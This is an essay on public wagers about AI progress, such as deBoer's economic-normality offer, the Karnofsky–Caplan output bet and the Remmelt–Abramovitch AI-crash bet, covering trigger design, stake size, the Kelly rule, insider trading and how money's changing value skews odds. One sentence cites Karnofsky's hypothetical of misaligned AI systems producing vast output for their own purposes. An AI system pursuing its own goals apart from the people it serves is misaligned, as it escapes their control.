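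Grilo turned the offer down. The sum was a large part of his savings, and he already agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, though he doubted that explosive growth would follow. Greenblatt's milestone was early enough for money to still be useful, but it concerned a stage of AI progress about which the two men mostly agreed. They might have disagreed about whether AI would do more than 99 per cent of the work, but Grilo thought that would be hard to define. He also pointed out that Greenblatt would have the money from the start, so Greenblatt didn't need an early milestone to profit from the bet.

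### Economic measures

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical about AI, offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the US economy would stay basically normal for three years. He based the bet on economic statistics because people can argue endlessly about whether something is AGI. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market in which people trade forecasts for play money, reproduces his 17 conditions. DeBoer would lose if any one failed.

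| Area | What must be true on 14 February 2029 |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18 per cent; at least 68 per cent of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force; no occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has lost half its jobs |
| Growth | Real output is between 30 per cent below and 35 per cent above its February 2026 level; productivity has grown by no more than 8 per cent in any year and 20 per cent in all |
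| Prices and shares | Inflation has averaged between −2 and 18 per cent; the S&P 500 share index is between 60 per cent below and 225 per cent above its February 2026 level |
| Companies | The median profit margin of the Fortune 500 is between 2 and 35 per cent; the five largest companies make up at most 65 per cent of the S&P 500 |
| White-collar work | Jobs in professional and business services are down by at most 35 per cent; jobs for developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together are down by at most 45 per cent; the real median wage in computing and mathematics is down by at most 60 per cent; graduates' wage premium is at least 30 per cent |
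| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60; the top 1 per cent get less than 35 per cent of income; the top 0.1 per cent own less than 30 per cent of wealth; median household income has fallen by at most 40 per cent relative to the mean |

Alexander wouldn't bet on 2029 but offered to make the same bet for 2036. This was a counter-offer, although *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) describes it as a conditional acceptance. As of 18 February 2026, the two had still not agreed to a bet, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarizes an interview with deBoer. In the interview, he complained that AI's boosters make extravagant claims and then retreat to longer dates.

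The complaint is fair when aimed at people who predict mass unemployment within two years, but Alexander's refusal was consistent with his beliefs. His figures give a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within three years after that. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6 per cent, and even then the jobs might not disappear until 2030. He could have won in other ways, because a single failed condition would have decided the bet in his favour. But traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61 per cent chance of winning, leaving Alexander 39 per cent, and with $5,000 staked on each side he would need more than 50 per cent to expect a profit.

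Much of that 39 per cent came from one condition. Manifold had a separate market on each part of the wager, and put the chance that no occupational category would lose half its jobs at 71 per cent, which left a 29 per cent chance that this condition would fail. DeBoer hadn't specified how narrow a category could be. If translators count as one, AI could halve their number while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, thought the clause rash for this reason, and one of deBoer's readers suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs. Another reader asked how often some category had halved in three years in the past, which deBoer should have found out before he made the offer.

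Most of the other conditions have the opposite fault. Unemployment could reach 17 per cent and output could fall by a quarter, and deBoer would still win a bet that the economy had stayed normal. In a comment on Kling's post, he explained that he had struggled to find thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't cross. Unemployment had been about 15 per cent during the pandemic, five or so years earlier. Wide limits keep him from losing the bet because of another pandemic, but they also let him win even if AI causes a good deal of disruption.

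Changing the date to 2036 would also require new limits. Kling gives deBoer about a 60 per cent chance of winning over three years but expects many or all of his benchmarks to be breached within six or eight. Some could be breached without AI. Real growth of just over 3 per cent a year would take output past the 35 per cent limit in ten years. Productivity grew by 2.7 per cent in 2025, according to TBPN Digest, and at that rate the cumulative gain would pass 20 per cent in seven years.

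Grilo's bet with the forecaster David Manheim depends only on US unemployment. If the monthly rate averages more than 8 per cent over 2027, Grilo will give $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice in January 2028. Otherwise, Manheim will give $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. The bet settles early, the figure is public, and averaging over twelve months keeps one bad month from deciding the result. If the rate started the year at 4 per cent and rose steadily, it would have to reach about 12 per cent by December to bring the average to 8 per cent.

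The bet is a poor test of beliefs about AI, however, as Manheim's own reasons show. He expects AI to advance quickly, but he was also pessimistic about economic policy under President Trump and thought a recession increasingly likely. He reasoned that if AI companies kept doing well, workers would probably lose jobs to AI, and if they didn't, the stock market might crash. Either could win him the bet. So could a shock unrelated to AI, since monthly unemployment rates averaged about 8.1 per cent in 2020. Thomas Kwa, a commenter who sided with Grilo, pointed out that AI could be very capable by 2027 without raising unemployment much, because people who lose jobs may find others in a booming economy. A recession can't set off a growth trigger like the one in the August 2026 bet, though other things might.

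Kwa suggested a physical measure instead, a rise in world energy use of more than 25 per cent in one year before 2035. He put the chance of this above 25 per cent, and said the median forecast was 30 per cent among AI experts and below 1 per cent among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). Such wide disagreement makes the event worth betting on, and energy use doesn't need to be corrected for prices. Grilo proposed staking $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, so Kwa would break even on average if the chance were 25 per cent. Kwa thought the odds favoured him but didn't want a large bet, partly because he expected financial markets to offer better terms on something so unlikely.

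### A trigger with two ends

Holden Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad, so his bet with Caplan covers both. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output, adjusted for inflation, is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even on average if the combined probability of the two outcomes is one in six.

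Either a quadrupling or a halving of world output would be extreme. To quadruple in twenty years, output would have to grow by about 7.2 per cent a year. If it grew at 3 per cent a year until 2038, it would then have to grow at nearly 18 per cent a year for six years. Karnofsky thinks he would have lost this bet over every earlier twenty-year period in history, so a win would be strong evidence that something unprecedented had happened. A win would not be evidence that AI was the cause, because a nuclear war could also halve world output.

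The loser must pay and concede in public within three months of the result becoming clear. If output collapsed in 2030, Karnofsky could collect without waiting until 2044, but Caplan can't collect before then. The stake is $5,000, adjusted for inflation, whether output quadruples or halves. That sum would probably matter little to Karnofsky after a quadrupling, but it might matter a great deal after a halving, if Caplan still had it. The parties could have set a separate stake for each of these outcomes.

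The terms refer to output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan has promised to count production that the statistics miss. Karnofsky's example is misaligned AI systems that make huge amounts of stuff for their own purposes, perhaps in outer space, without enriching or attacking people. The clause protects Karnofsky from losing because statisticians left out most of the economy, but it requires somebody to value goods that no human buys. One commenter assumed that a vast surplus of unwanted zucchini would add nothing to real output, which is how economists normally think. By that standard the AI systems' output might also be worth nothing, and the clause gives no other standard.

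Caplan will decide who wins. He acknowledges that this makes him "the judge in my own case" and says he will try to deserve Karnofsky's trust. The wording also gives Karnofsky some protection, because he only has to have made it "plausible", in Caplan's opinion, that output crossed one of the thresholds. This seems fine for a $5,000 bet with a professor who bets in public and would look bad if he cheated, but it would be a strange way to settle a bet as large as the value of a house.

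If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is known, no money changes hands, but a backup judge will still name an official winner. Caplan has listed three people for the role, beginning with Alex Tabarrok. This suits two people who care mainly about having a record of who won. But it weakens the lower end of the trigger as a financial bet, because a disaster big enough to halve world output could easily kill one of them, and Karnofsky or his heirs would then get nothing.

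### Betting on policy instead

In 2026 Simon Lermen, another AI safety researcher, proposed that people who fear extinction should bet that governments will adopt protective policies. Examples include a US moratorium on data centres before 2030, a meaningful agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI, and a US federal AI safety law. If the policy they bet on is adopted, the pessimist expects to live longer and has more use for the winnings. If it isn't, the pessimist loses money that they expected to have little time to spend.

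Suppose a market offers 9 to 1 against a moratorium and a pessimist agrees that its chance is 10 per cent. In plain dollars a $100 bet is worth nothing to her. But if she thinks money will do her only 40 per cent as much good without a moratorium, the $100 she might lose counts as $40, and on average she gains

0.1 × 900 − 0.9 × 40 = $54.

The other side needn't have any opinion about extinction. Anyone who thinks a moratorium unlikely will do, and everybody should be alive to settle.

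It is less clear which side a pessimist should take. One commenter, who wanted money to reduce the risk, thought it would be most useful if decent policies passed or only just failed, because excellent policies would mostly solve the problem, and if nothing came close, people would be doomed anyway. Lermen had been thinking of money to spend on oneself, which is a simpler case. Even then, good policy might lead to a safe superintelligence and so much wealth that money hardly mattered. Another commenter noted that a $100 bet on a moratorium also gives other people a $100 incentive to block it, and ties up money that could have gone to campaigning for it.

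Betting on a moratorium may work as a hedge, but it does little to test a disagreement about AI. Congress could pass one for other reasons, such as voters' anger about electricity bills. Lermen concedes that someone who doesn't expect AGI may have no strong view on whether a moratorium will pass. And if the policy worked, it would prevent the disaster the two sides disagreed about.

### Testing a trigger before agreeing to it

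- Each side should write down when it expects to be paid if it is right, and when it needs the money. Statistics add a delay. Grilo's energy bet covered years up to 2034 but would have paid in July 2035, because its source, Our World in Data, updates its figures in June.
- Both sides should state a probability for the exact trigger. If the numbers are close, they need a different trigger, however much they disagree about AI.
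- Check how often the trigger would have happened in the past. One reader of deBoer's offer proposed a limit of 28 per cent on annual US growth, about one and a half times the record of 18.9 per cent in 1942. That rules out most false alarms, but it also rules out a great deal of transformation.
- Turn rates into ordinary numbers. A commenter on Lermen's proposal offered to bet that deaths caused by AI would exceed 0.001 per 100,000 people by 2050. In a world of 8 billion that is 80 deaths, which a few bad crashes of self-driving vehicles could cause.
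- If there is a list of conditions, find the one most likely to decide the bet and ask whether the bet would still be worth making on that condition alone.
- Look at the test questions or the table of statistics itself before betting, which Barnett did with MATH only afterwards.
- Describe a world in which the trigger happens without transformative AI, and one in which transformative AI arrives without the trigger. If either is easy to imagine, the wording needs more work.
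- Decide what a deliberate slowdown would do to the bet. One person who wanted to bet with Barnett and Besiroglu asked to cancel if the major AI companies held back development. Someone then asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 would count, and he wasn't sure.

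## Choosing the size of the stake

Once both sides have agreed on a trigger, they have to decide how much to bet. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey faced this problem in 1926, when he argued that the way to measure the strength of a person's belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds they will accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had independently developed much the same theory by 1928. Ramsey thought that any money bets should be for the smallest possible stakes, but he worried that tiny stakes would also spoil the measurement, because of people's "reluctance to bother about trifles".

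He therefore measured stakes in utility, meaning how much good they do the bettor. De Finetti used money, at least in his early papers. He had his students quote odds on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter knew more about football than anyone else and nearly always did best.

In *The subjective theory*, the philosopher Gillies tells this story and sides with de Finetti. His rule is that a stake should be small enough not to damage the bettor financially but large enough to make the bettor think seriously. Someone with only £500 in savings shouldn't bet it all on whether it will rain tomorrow, but a billionaire could reasonably bet that amount.

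Gillies thinks an experimenter could usually find a suitable amount, but he has in mind a psychologist working with a cooperative volunteer. The volunteer must name a probability before learning which side of the bet he will get, so he gains nothing by misstating it. Two people arguing about AI already know their sides, and each wants good terms. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, note that once another person can choose which bets to take, strategy and that person's information distort the answers.

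### When a large stake moves the break-even point

The simple break-even formula, L/(L + G), assumes that every dollar is equally valuable. De Finetti called this assumption "rigidity in the face of risk", and Angelini and Maturo compare it with ordinary risk aversion. Diecidue and Wakker consider it reasonable for small stakes. It fails for large ones.

Suppose Ada and Ben each have $100,000, and Ada risks $10,000 to win $40,000 of Ben's. Assume that both have logarithmic utility, which means that the same percentage change in wealth matters equally to a rich person and a poor one. Ada's wealth will rise by 40 per cent or fall by 10 per cent, so she breaks even when

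*p* ln 1.4 + (1 − *p*) ln 0.9 = 0,

which gives a *p* of about 23.8 per cent instead of 20. Ben's wealth will fall by 40 per cent or rise by 10 per cent. He should accept only if he puts the chance of the trigger below about 15.7 per cent. The next table repeats the sum for other stakes at the same odds.

| Ada risks | Ben risks | Ada accepts above | Ben accepts below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 | 20.04% | 19.96% |
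| $1,000 | $4,000 | 20.4% | 19.6% |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 23.8% | 15.7% |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | 27.5% | 10.2% |

If Ada's probability is 22 per cent and Ben's is 17, they can bet $1,000 against $4,000 but not $10,000 against $40,000, although their disagreement is the same. If Ada's is 30 per cent and Ben's is 5, both would accept even the bet in the bottom row. The more strongly two people disagree, the larger the bet they can both accept despite their caution. Refusing a large bet therefore doesn't show that they agree.

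For small bets there is a shortcut. A bettor with wealth W and logarithmic utility needs an extra margin of about

L × G / (2W(L + G))

beyond the plain break-even probability. For $1,000 against $4,000 and wealth of $100,000, this comes to 0.4 of a percentage point. One historian of finance, Mark Rubinstein, credits de Finetti himself with early work, in 1952, on the premium that a cautious person needs before taking a small bet. Kadane and Bellone (2009), in *De Finetti on Risk Aversion*, examine how far he deserves the credit.

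Reducing the stake doesn't solve the problem that the value of money may depend on whether the event happens. If a dollar will be half as useful to Ada after the trigger, both a $4 prize and a $40,000 prize will be worth half as much to her.

### The Kelly rule

Professional gamblers and some investors choose their stakes by the Kelly rule. If *p* is the probability that the bettor will win, in the bettor's own opinion, and *q* is the break-even probability, the share of wealth to stake is

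*f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

This share maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth and, over a long series of similar bets, the rate at which that wealth grows. Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, works through a bet with an even chance of winning. The share is then 25 per cent of the bettor's wealth at odds of 2 to 1, and 40 per cent at 5 to 1.

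Those stakes are large, and the recommended stake for a sceptic about AI can be much larger. Ada, who thinks she is 30 per cent likely to win and needs 20 per cent to break even, should stake 12.5 per cent of her wealth. Ben thinks he is 95 per cent likely to win and needs 80 per cent to break even, so he should stake (0.95 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 75 per cent. If he has $100,000, he should put up $75,000 to win $18,750.

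But *p* is only Ben's opinion. If the real chance of the trigger is 20 per cent, he has a one in five chance of losing three-quarters of his money on a bet that earns him nothing on average. He also can't correct his estimate as a card player could after a few evenings of play, because he makes only one bet and waits until 2033.

The economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton objected to the rule on different grounds, arguing that fast growth in wealth doesn't matter if it involves more risk than the person is willing to bear. Samuelson made the case in a two-page article written in words of one syllable, and later called the rule a "complete swindle". Defenders reply that the rule does produce the fastest growth. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether Ben should care about growing his wealth as fast as possible.

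Cautious bettors often stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Zambrano describes a justification for this in which the bettor takes a weighted average of his own probability and the one implied by the odds, because whoever offers the odds may know something. If Ben gives the two equal weight, his estimate of the trigger's chance rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent and his stake falls by half, to $37,500. To reduce it to $4,000, he would have to give his own estimate only about 5 per cent of the weight, and people who offer bets in public seldom have so little confidence in their own estimates.

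Haggling over odds makes matters worse because it can lead a bettor to stake too much. In a puzzle named after the computer scientist Todd Proebsting, a Kelly bettor with an even chance of winning accepts odds of 2 to 1 and stakes 25 per cent of his wealth. He is then offered 5 to 1 and, following the Kelly rule, adds another 22.5 per cent. He now has 47.5 per cent at risk, but would have staked only 40 per cent if offered 5 to 1 at the start. If the odds keep doubling, he eventually risks nearly everything. Zambrano shows that fractional Kelly has the same weakness, as do the rules that Samuelson and Merton would prefer. Bettors avoid it only if they lose confidence very rapidly as the odds on offer improve. Two people negotiating in a comment thread can protect themselves more simply by fixing the most that each can lose before they bargain over odds.

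### The bet on an AI market crash

In May 2025 a forum user named Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, at least two of these three things have to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
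- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the last of 2026.

The break-even probability is one in six. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about a quarter and Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4 per cent, so they expected to gain an average of $2,500 and $3,800 respectively.

Abramovitch has nearly won the bet. In November 2026 Polymarket's real-money market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5 per cent chance that Anthropic would be worth between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion at its IPO. With revenue of $400 million, that would be about 4,000 times its yearly revenue. Without the Anthropic condition, Remmelt needs both of the other conditions to be met, and by early December he had less than a month left.

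When they announced the bet, one commenter said he liked the fairly large amounts. Another, titotal, asked what advantage they had over $50 against $250. Abramovitch answered that small bets allow "cheap signaling", whereas larger ones make people at least a little more serious, and added that he had offered to bet more. A third commenter, Jason, replied that a bet's size should be judged relative to the bettor's income and resources, because the raw sum overstates how serious rich people are compared with students or people in poor countries. Remmelt agreed, and said that he didn't have a high income.

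Jason's point is right, and it makes a bet of $5,000 against $25,000 hard to interpret. The sums show the odds, but outsiders don't know what either man owns, so they can't tell which of them risked more relative to his wealth.

Remmelt's later change of mind is some evidence for Abramovitch's side of the argument. Eleven days after the announcement, he wrote that his chance of winning was more like one in eight, since it was hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. On that estimate he would lose $1,250 on average, but he said he would stick to the commitment. Under the Kelly rule, he should have staked 10 per cent of his wealth at his first estimate and nothing at his second. Perhaps the $5,000 made him think harder, or perhaps the comments did. Either way, he had already committed by then, and a week's pause between agreeing on terms and committing to them would have been little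 trouble.

### Finding a stake that both sides feel

Grilo first suggested to Manheim a bet in which Grilo would pay $10,000 if he lost and receive $5,000 if he won. Manheim said he would do it for $2,000 against $1,000, and Grilo agreed. The odds stayed the same, so cutting the stakes to a fifth made the bet no less fair to either of them. This is a good way to settle stakes because Manheim got the smaller bet he wanted without having to explain his finances.

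It does nothing to ensure that the bet is large enough, however. A fuller procedure would go like this:

1. Agree on the odds first, using a break-even probability between the two sides' beliefs.
2. Each side privately writes down a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the smallest loss that would make that person spend a day checking the evidence. The ceiling is the largest loss that person could pay in a bad year without borrowing or giving up anything important.
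3. Use the odds to convert both ranges into the same units and look for an overlap.
4. If there is one, choose a figure inside it, nearer the bottom if either person doubts that the other will be able to pay.
5. Wait a week, then ask both sides for their probabilities again before they commit.

Suppose Ada has $20,000 in savings and Ben has $500,000. Ada's floor is $200 and her ceiling is $1,000. Ben's are $2,000 and $10,000. At 4 to 1, Ben's range matches stakes of $500 to $2,500 from Ada, so any stake of hers from $500 to $1,000 suits both. They might settle on $750 against $3,000. By the shortcut above, Ada then needs to believe she has about a 21.5 per cent chance of winning, instead of 20. Ben, who is much richer, needs almost no extra margin.

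If Ben wouldn't take any loss below $10,000 seriously, no stake suits both of them at 4 to 1, because Ada would have to risk $2,500. But their beliefs are far enough apart that they can change the odds. At 10 to 1, Ada risks $1,000 against Ben's $10,000. The break-even probability is about 9 per cent, so Ben, who believes 5 per cent, still expects to gain $450. Longer odds can make a bet matter to a rich sceptic while limiting what a poorer believer can lose. This works less well for a rich believer and a poor sceptic, because they need short odds, which the believer must be more confident to accept.

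Savings are a better guide to the size of a stake than total wealth, since few people will sell a house to pay a debt to a stranger. Income matters too, especially for a student with no savings and good prospects. Such a student may find a stake easier to judge in weeks of take-home pay than as a percentage.

### Influence over the trigger

A stake that makes people think harder may also change how they act, most directly by giving someone a reason to cause or prevent the trigger. A candidate who bets on losing an election, for example, can easily lose on purpose. Kalshi, the leading US-based prediction market, has suspended three candidates for Congress for betting on their own races, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

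Remmelt and Abramovitch ran into a milder form of the problem when they tried to define a crash. They considered using the amount that OpenAI or Anthropic raised in its next investment round, but Abramovitch pointed out that a company might just do a small top-up round, which would look like a collapse in funding. They also considered Anthropic's valuation. Remmelt worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had no choice, much as homeowners hold on to their houses in a downturn. The executives would be doing this to protect the company, not to influence the bet, but it could still make Remmelt lose. The two men settled on revenue, which was harder for a company to influence. However, Remmelt thought that a crash would probably show up in investment first and that subscriptions might mostly hold up, so revenue missed much of what he was predicting.

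Whether a stake is too large depends on what it would cost a bettor to manipulate the trigger. Nobody could raise US output per person by 15 per cent to win a bet, but an engineer who could delay a product release by a day at no cost to himself has a reason to do it for almost any sum. With a trigger like the product release, reducing the stake helps only a little, and it is better to choose another trigger or counterparty.

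### Insiders at AI companies

Inside information makes a bet unfair to the other side, even though it doesn't change the event. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the story at length. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

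Data in the same story suggest that this was not an isolated case. Gizmodo reports that Unusual Whales, a firm that tracks financial trades, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely to come from people with inside knowledge of OpenAI. Some were bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. According to Slashdot's extract, 13 newly created accounts together bet $309,486 before OpenAI launched its web browser.

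This suggests that insiders made the trades, but doesn't prove it. Anyone who searches a large market afterwards for new accounts that guessed right will find some, and we can't count all the flagged accounts as cheats without knowing how many new accounts guessed wrong. A rush of new accounts into one market just before a launch is harder to explain as luck.

In the largest case so far, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges on 27 May 2026 against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he used confidential Google data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made a profit of about $1.2 million. The charges are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and no court had ruled on them at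 that point. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), the bets were on which celebrities would top Google's "Year in Search" rankings. They had nothing to do with the future of AI, but employees of AI companies could make the same kind of bet on a model's release or its test scores.

According to Fortune (2026), one bet described in the complaint was that the musician d4vd would be the year's most searched person, at a time when the market price implied a chance near zero. Inside knowledge is most profitable at long odds. If a contract that pays a dollar costs one cent, a winning $1,000 stake makes a profit of $99,000. A cap on the insider's stake would therefore give little protection, and someone offering long odds should think mainly about how much they could lose.

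Companies, exchanges and regulators have all responded:

- OpenAI told WIRED that its policies forbid employees to use confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". The word "including" suggests that a private bet would break the policy too.
- Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading, as Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*, reported. The exchange opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and, by its own account, more than that in the first three months of 2026. ABC News describes staff searching social media and employment records for links between bettors and events.
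- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the United States, filed a civil complaint against Spagnuolo on the day prosecutors announced the charges.
- On 23 November 2026 the CFTC announced a final rule on the data that exchanges must report about certain event contracts, set out in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). From 29 January 2027 exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

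Other employers are catching up. Parisi reports in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* that lawyers and personnel specialists now advise companies to write policies and train staff.

No one monitors a private bet for insider trading, but the parties usually know each other's names, unlike traders on Polymarket. Each can state in the terms where they work, whether they hold shares in any company the trigger depends on, and that they have no confidential information about it. The agreement can cancel the bet if any of these statements turns out to be false. A bettor can also apply Zambrano's weighted average. If an engineer at an AI company is unusually keen to bet that a model will pass some test by June, the offer is evidence that it will.

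### Judging, defending and advertising

When one of the bettors is also the judge, as Caplan is in his bet with Karnofsky, the stake should be well below what the judge's reputation is worth. A cynic who would pay $20,000 to keep a name for honesty would gain by cheating on a $100,000 bet, but not on a $5,000 one. A large stake can also sway an honest judge, because people find reasons that favour them more convincing. Barnett's early concession was generous, but it was easier because he had lost two $500 bets rather than two $50,000 ones. If the stake is more than a few thousand dollars, or whatever sum it would hurt the judge to lose, the bettors should ask an outsider to judge.

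People who have bet publicly may also keep defending their view to avoid looking foolish, and a bigger stake gives them more to defend. This isn't inevitable, as Remmelt showed by publicly halving his estimate within two weeks. It might help if both sides agreed to publish an updated probability each year, with no effect on who gets paid. Letting them buy their way out often won't work, because they won't agree on a price. At one in eight, Remmelt should have been willing to pay up to $1,250 to cancel, but Abramovitch, still at 4 per cent, would have wanted at least $3,800. A buyout is possible only if the two sides' estimates move closer together, and by then the bet has already served much of its purpose.

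Money staked on a bet could also have been used for something else. Remmelt regards his side as a hedge and planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist weakened AI companies. If he loses, that cause doesn't get his $5,000 either. Whether this matters depends on what the winner does with the money, and Abramovitch said he would probably donate his winnings. Time spent negotiating is a clearer loss. If two people each spend twenty hours on it and value an hour at $50, they have used $2,000 worth of time, which is more than the total stakes in several of the bets people have made on AI.

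Then there are bets that somebody expects to lose and makes anyway. Let A be the value to a bettor of the attention the bet brings. The bettor will accept if

*p*G − (1 − *p*)L + A

is above zero. In Remmelt's bet, L is $5,000 and G is $25,000. If he had valued the publicity at $2,000, his break-even probability would have dropped from 16.7 to 10 per cent. (There is no sign that he did value it like that.) At ten times the stakes, the same $2,000 would have lowered it only to 16 per cent. With titotal's stakes of $50 and $250, publicity worth just $50 would have made the bet worth taking for someone who was certain to lose.

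A larger stake makes a bet more informative because it outweighs the side benefits of betting, even if it doesn't make anybody think harder. This answers titotal better than Abramovitch's reply did. But the argument has a limit, because bigger bets get more attention. A $300,000 bet is newsworthy in a way that a $50 bet in a forum comment isn't. For a company or campaign with a large advertising budget, even a six-figure loss could be a cheap way to look confident. Onlookers should compare the stake with what the bettor, or the bettor's employer, might gain if people believed the claim.

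Someone who wants publicity may not even need a named counterparty. On Polymarket, traders had exchanged only $12,323 on the outcome that Anthropic would be worth less than $1.25 trillion, out of $319,365 across all outcomes. In a market that thin, a few thousand dollars might move a price that journalists then quote as the market's forecast. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but they would have to notice the change and think it worth their time.

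### From one bettor to a whole economy

These effects all change the choices of particular people or companies. Some people worry more broadly that betting on AI could change the course of the economy or of AI itself. The presenter of On Point's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics* raises the possibility that prediction markets will influence business decisions, elections and foreign policy.

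It doesn't take much money to tempt an insider when a bet depends on a single decision. The accounts that bet before OpenAI's browser launch put up about $300,000, which is plenty to tempt an employee to leak a date, or perhaps to change one. The damage there would be limited to one product or one company's secrets. It could be more serious if the decision were whether to release a dangerous model, and nobody who helps make such a decision should bet on it.

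Settling private bets on AI seems unlikely to have a noticeable effect on a whole national economy until the bets reach hundreds of billions of dollars or banks start lending against them. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year. One per cent of that is $300 billion, or about a million bets the size of the one made in August 2026. Even bets on that scale would only move money from losers to winners. Total spending would fall if the losers cut back by more than the winners spent, or if so many losers failed to pay that the winners' creditors got into trouble.

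Prediction markets are growing fast. Parisi reports that people trade tens of billions of dollars a month on Kalshi and Polymarket. That figure counts every trade on every subject, and the same money can change hands many times, so the amount at risk on AI at any moment must be far smaller. Traders had exchanged about $319,000 on the value of Anthropic, a company they valued at around five million times that amount. Its shareholders have a far larger bet on AI and much more influence over what happens.

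## Setting odds when the event changes what money is worth

However small the bet, the odds Ada accepts depend on both how likely she thinks the trigger is and how much the money would help her if the trigger occurred.

Let *r* be the value to Ada of a dollar if the trigger happens, divided by the value to her of a dollar in the same year if it doesn't. In most election bets, *r* is close to 1. Because *r* compares two outcomes in the same year, it doesn't measure whether Ada prefers money now or later. If she expects to need money less in 2033 than she does now, with or without AI, she has a reason to want it early, but her *r* is still 1.

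Now take a ticket that pays $1 if the trigger happens, and call its price *q*. With probability *p* Ada gains 1 − *q* dollars, each worth *r* to her. With probability 1 − *p* she loses *q* dollars, each worth 1. The price is fair to her when

*pr*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*,

which gives

*q* = *pr*/(*pr* + 1 − *p*).

It is quicker to turn the probability into odds and multiply by *r*. Ada's 30 per cent equals odds of 3 to 7. If a dollar will be worth a fifth as much after the trigger, the odds become 0.6 to 7, or about 8 per cent. If it will be worth twice as much, they become 6 to 7, or about 46 per cent.

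| *r* | Fair price for Ada, who believes 30% | Fair price for Ben, who believes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 46.2% | 9.5% |

For a bet of L against G, the break-even probability is L/(L + *r*G). Ada's bet of $100 against $400 breaks even at a 56 per cent chance of the trigger if *r* is 0.2, but at only 11 per cent if *r* is 2. In an extinction *r* is zero, so no payout would make the bet worthwhile.

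If Ada and Ben have the same *r*, they can always find odds that suit them both, because their fair prices move in the same direction. But if Ada's *r* is 0.1 and Ben's is 1, her fair price is 4.1 per cent and his is 5 per cent. At a price in between, Ben would bet on the trigger and Ada against it, so an onlooker would wrongly think that Ben considered the trigger more likely than Ada did.

### One set of choices, many beliefs

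Inferring Ada's belief from her price requires knowing her *r*. If her fair price is 20 per cent, she may think the event is 20 per cent likely and have an *r* of 1, or 50 per cent likely with an *r* of 0.25, or 5 per cent likely with an *r* of 4.75.

The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made this point with an example about dollars and yen. In a simplified version, everyone knows that a dollar will buy 100 yen if the trigger happens and 200 yen if it doesn't. Carla is indifferent between getting $1 if it happens and $1 if it doesn't. An observer who thinks in dollars concludes that she believes the chance is 50 per cent. But Carla could change her dollar into yen in either case, so she must be indifferent between 100 yen if the trigger happens and 200 yen if it doesn't. An observer who thinks in yen concludes that she believes the trigger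 is twice as likely to happen as not, a chance of 67 per cent.

Each observer has assumed that his own currency is worth the same to Carla either way. They can't both be right, and watching her make more bets won't show which of them is, if either, because every bet in dollars is also a bet in yen. So choices between bets alone can't separate what people believe from what they value.

The same thing happens with dollars and shares. Barnett staked $500 worth of a stock index against Caplan's $2,000 worth, so counting in index units, Barnett breaks even if the trigger has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If the index would be worth twice as much with the trigger as without it, he is risking $500 to win $4,000, and his break-even chance in dollars is about 11 per cent.

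De Finetti thought an observer could ignore such complications if the payments were small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the bettor's fortune, apart from the bet, must also not depend on the event. A meteorologist betting on tomorrow's rain roughly meets this condition, but hardly anyone betting on transformative AI does, because it could change the value of their job, pension and house.

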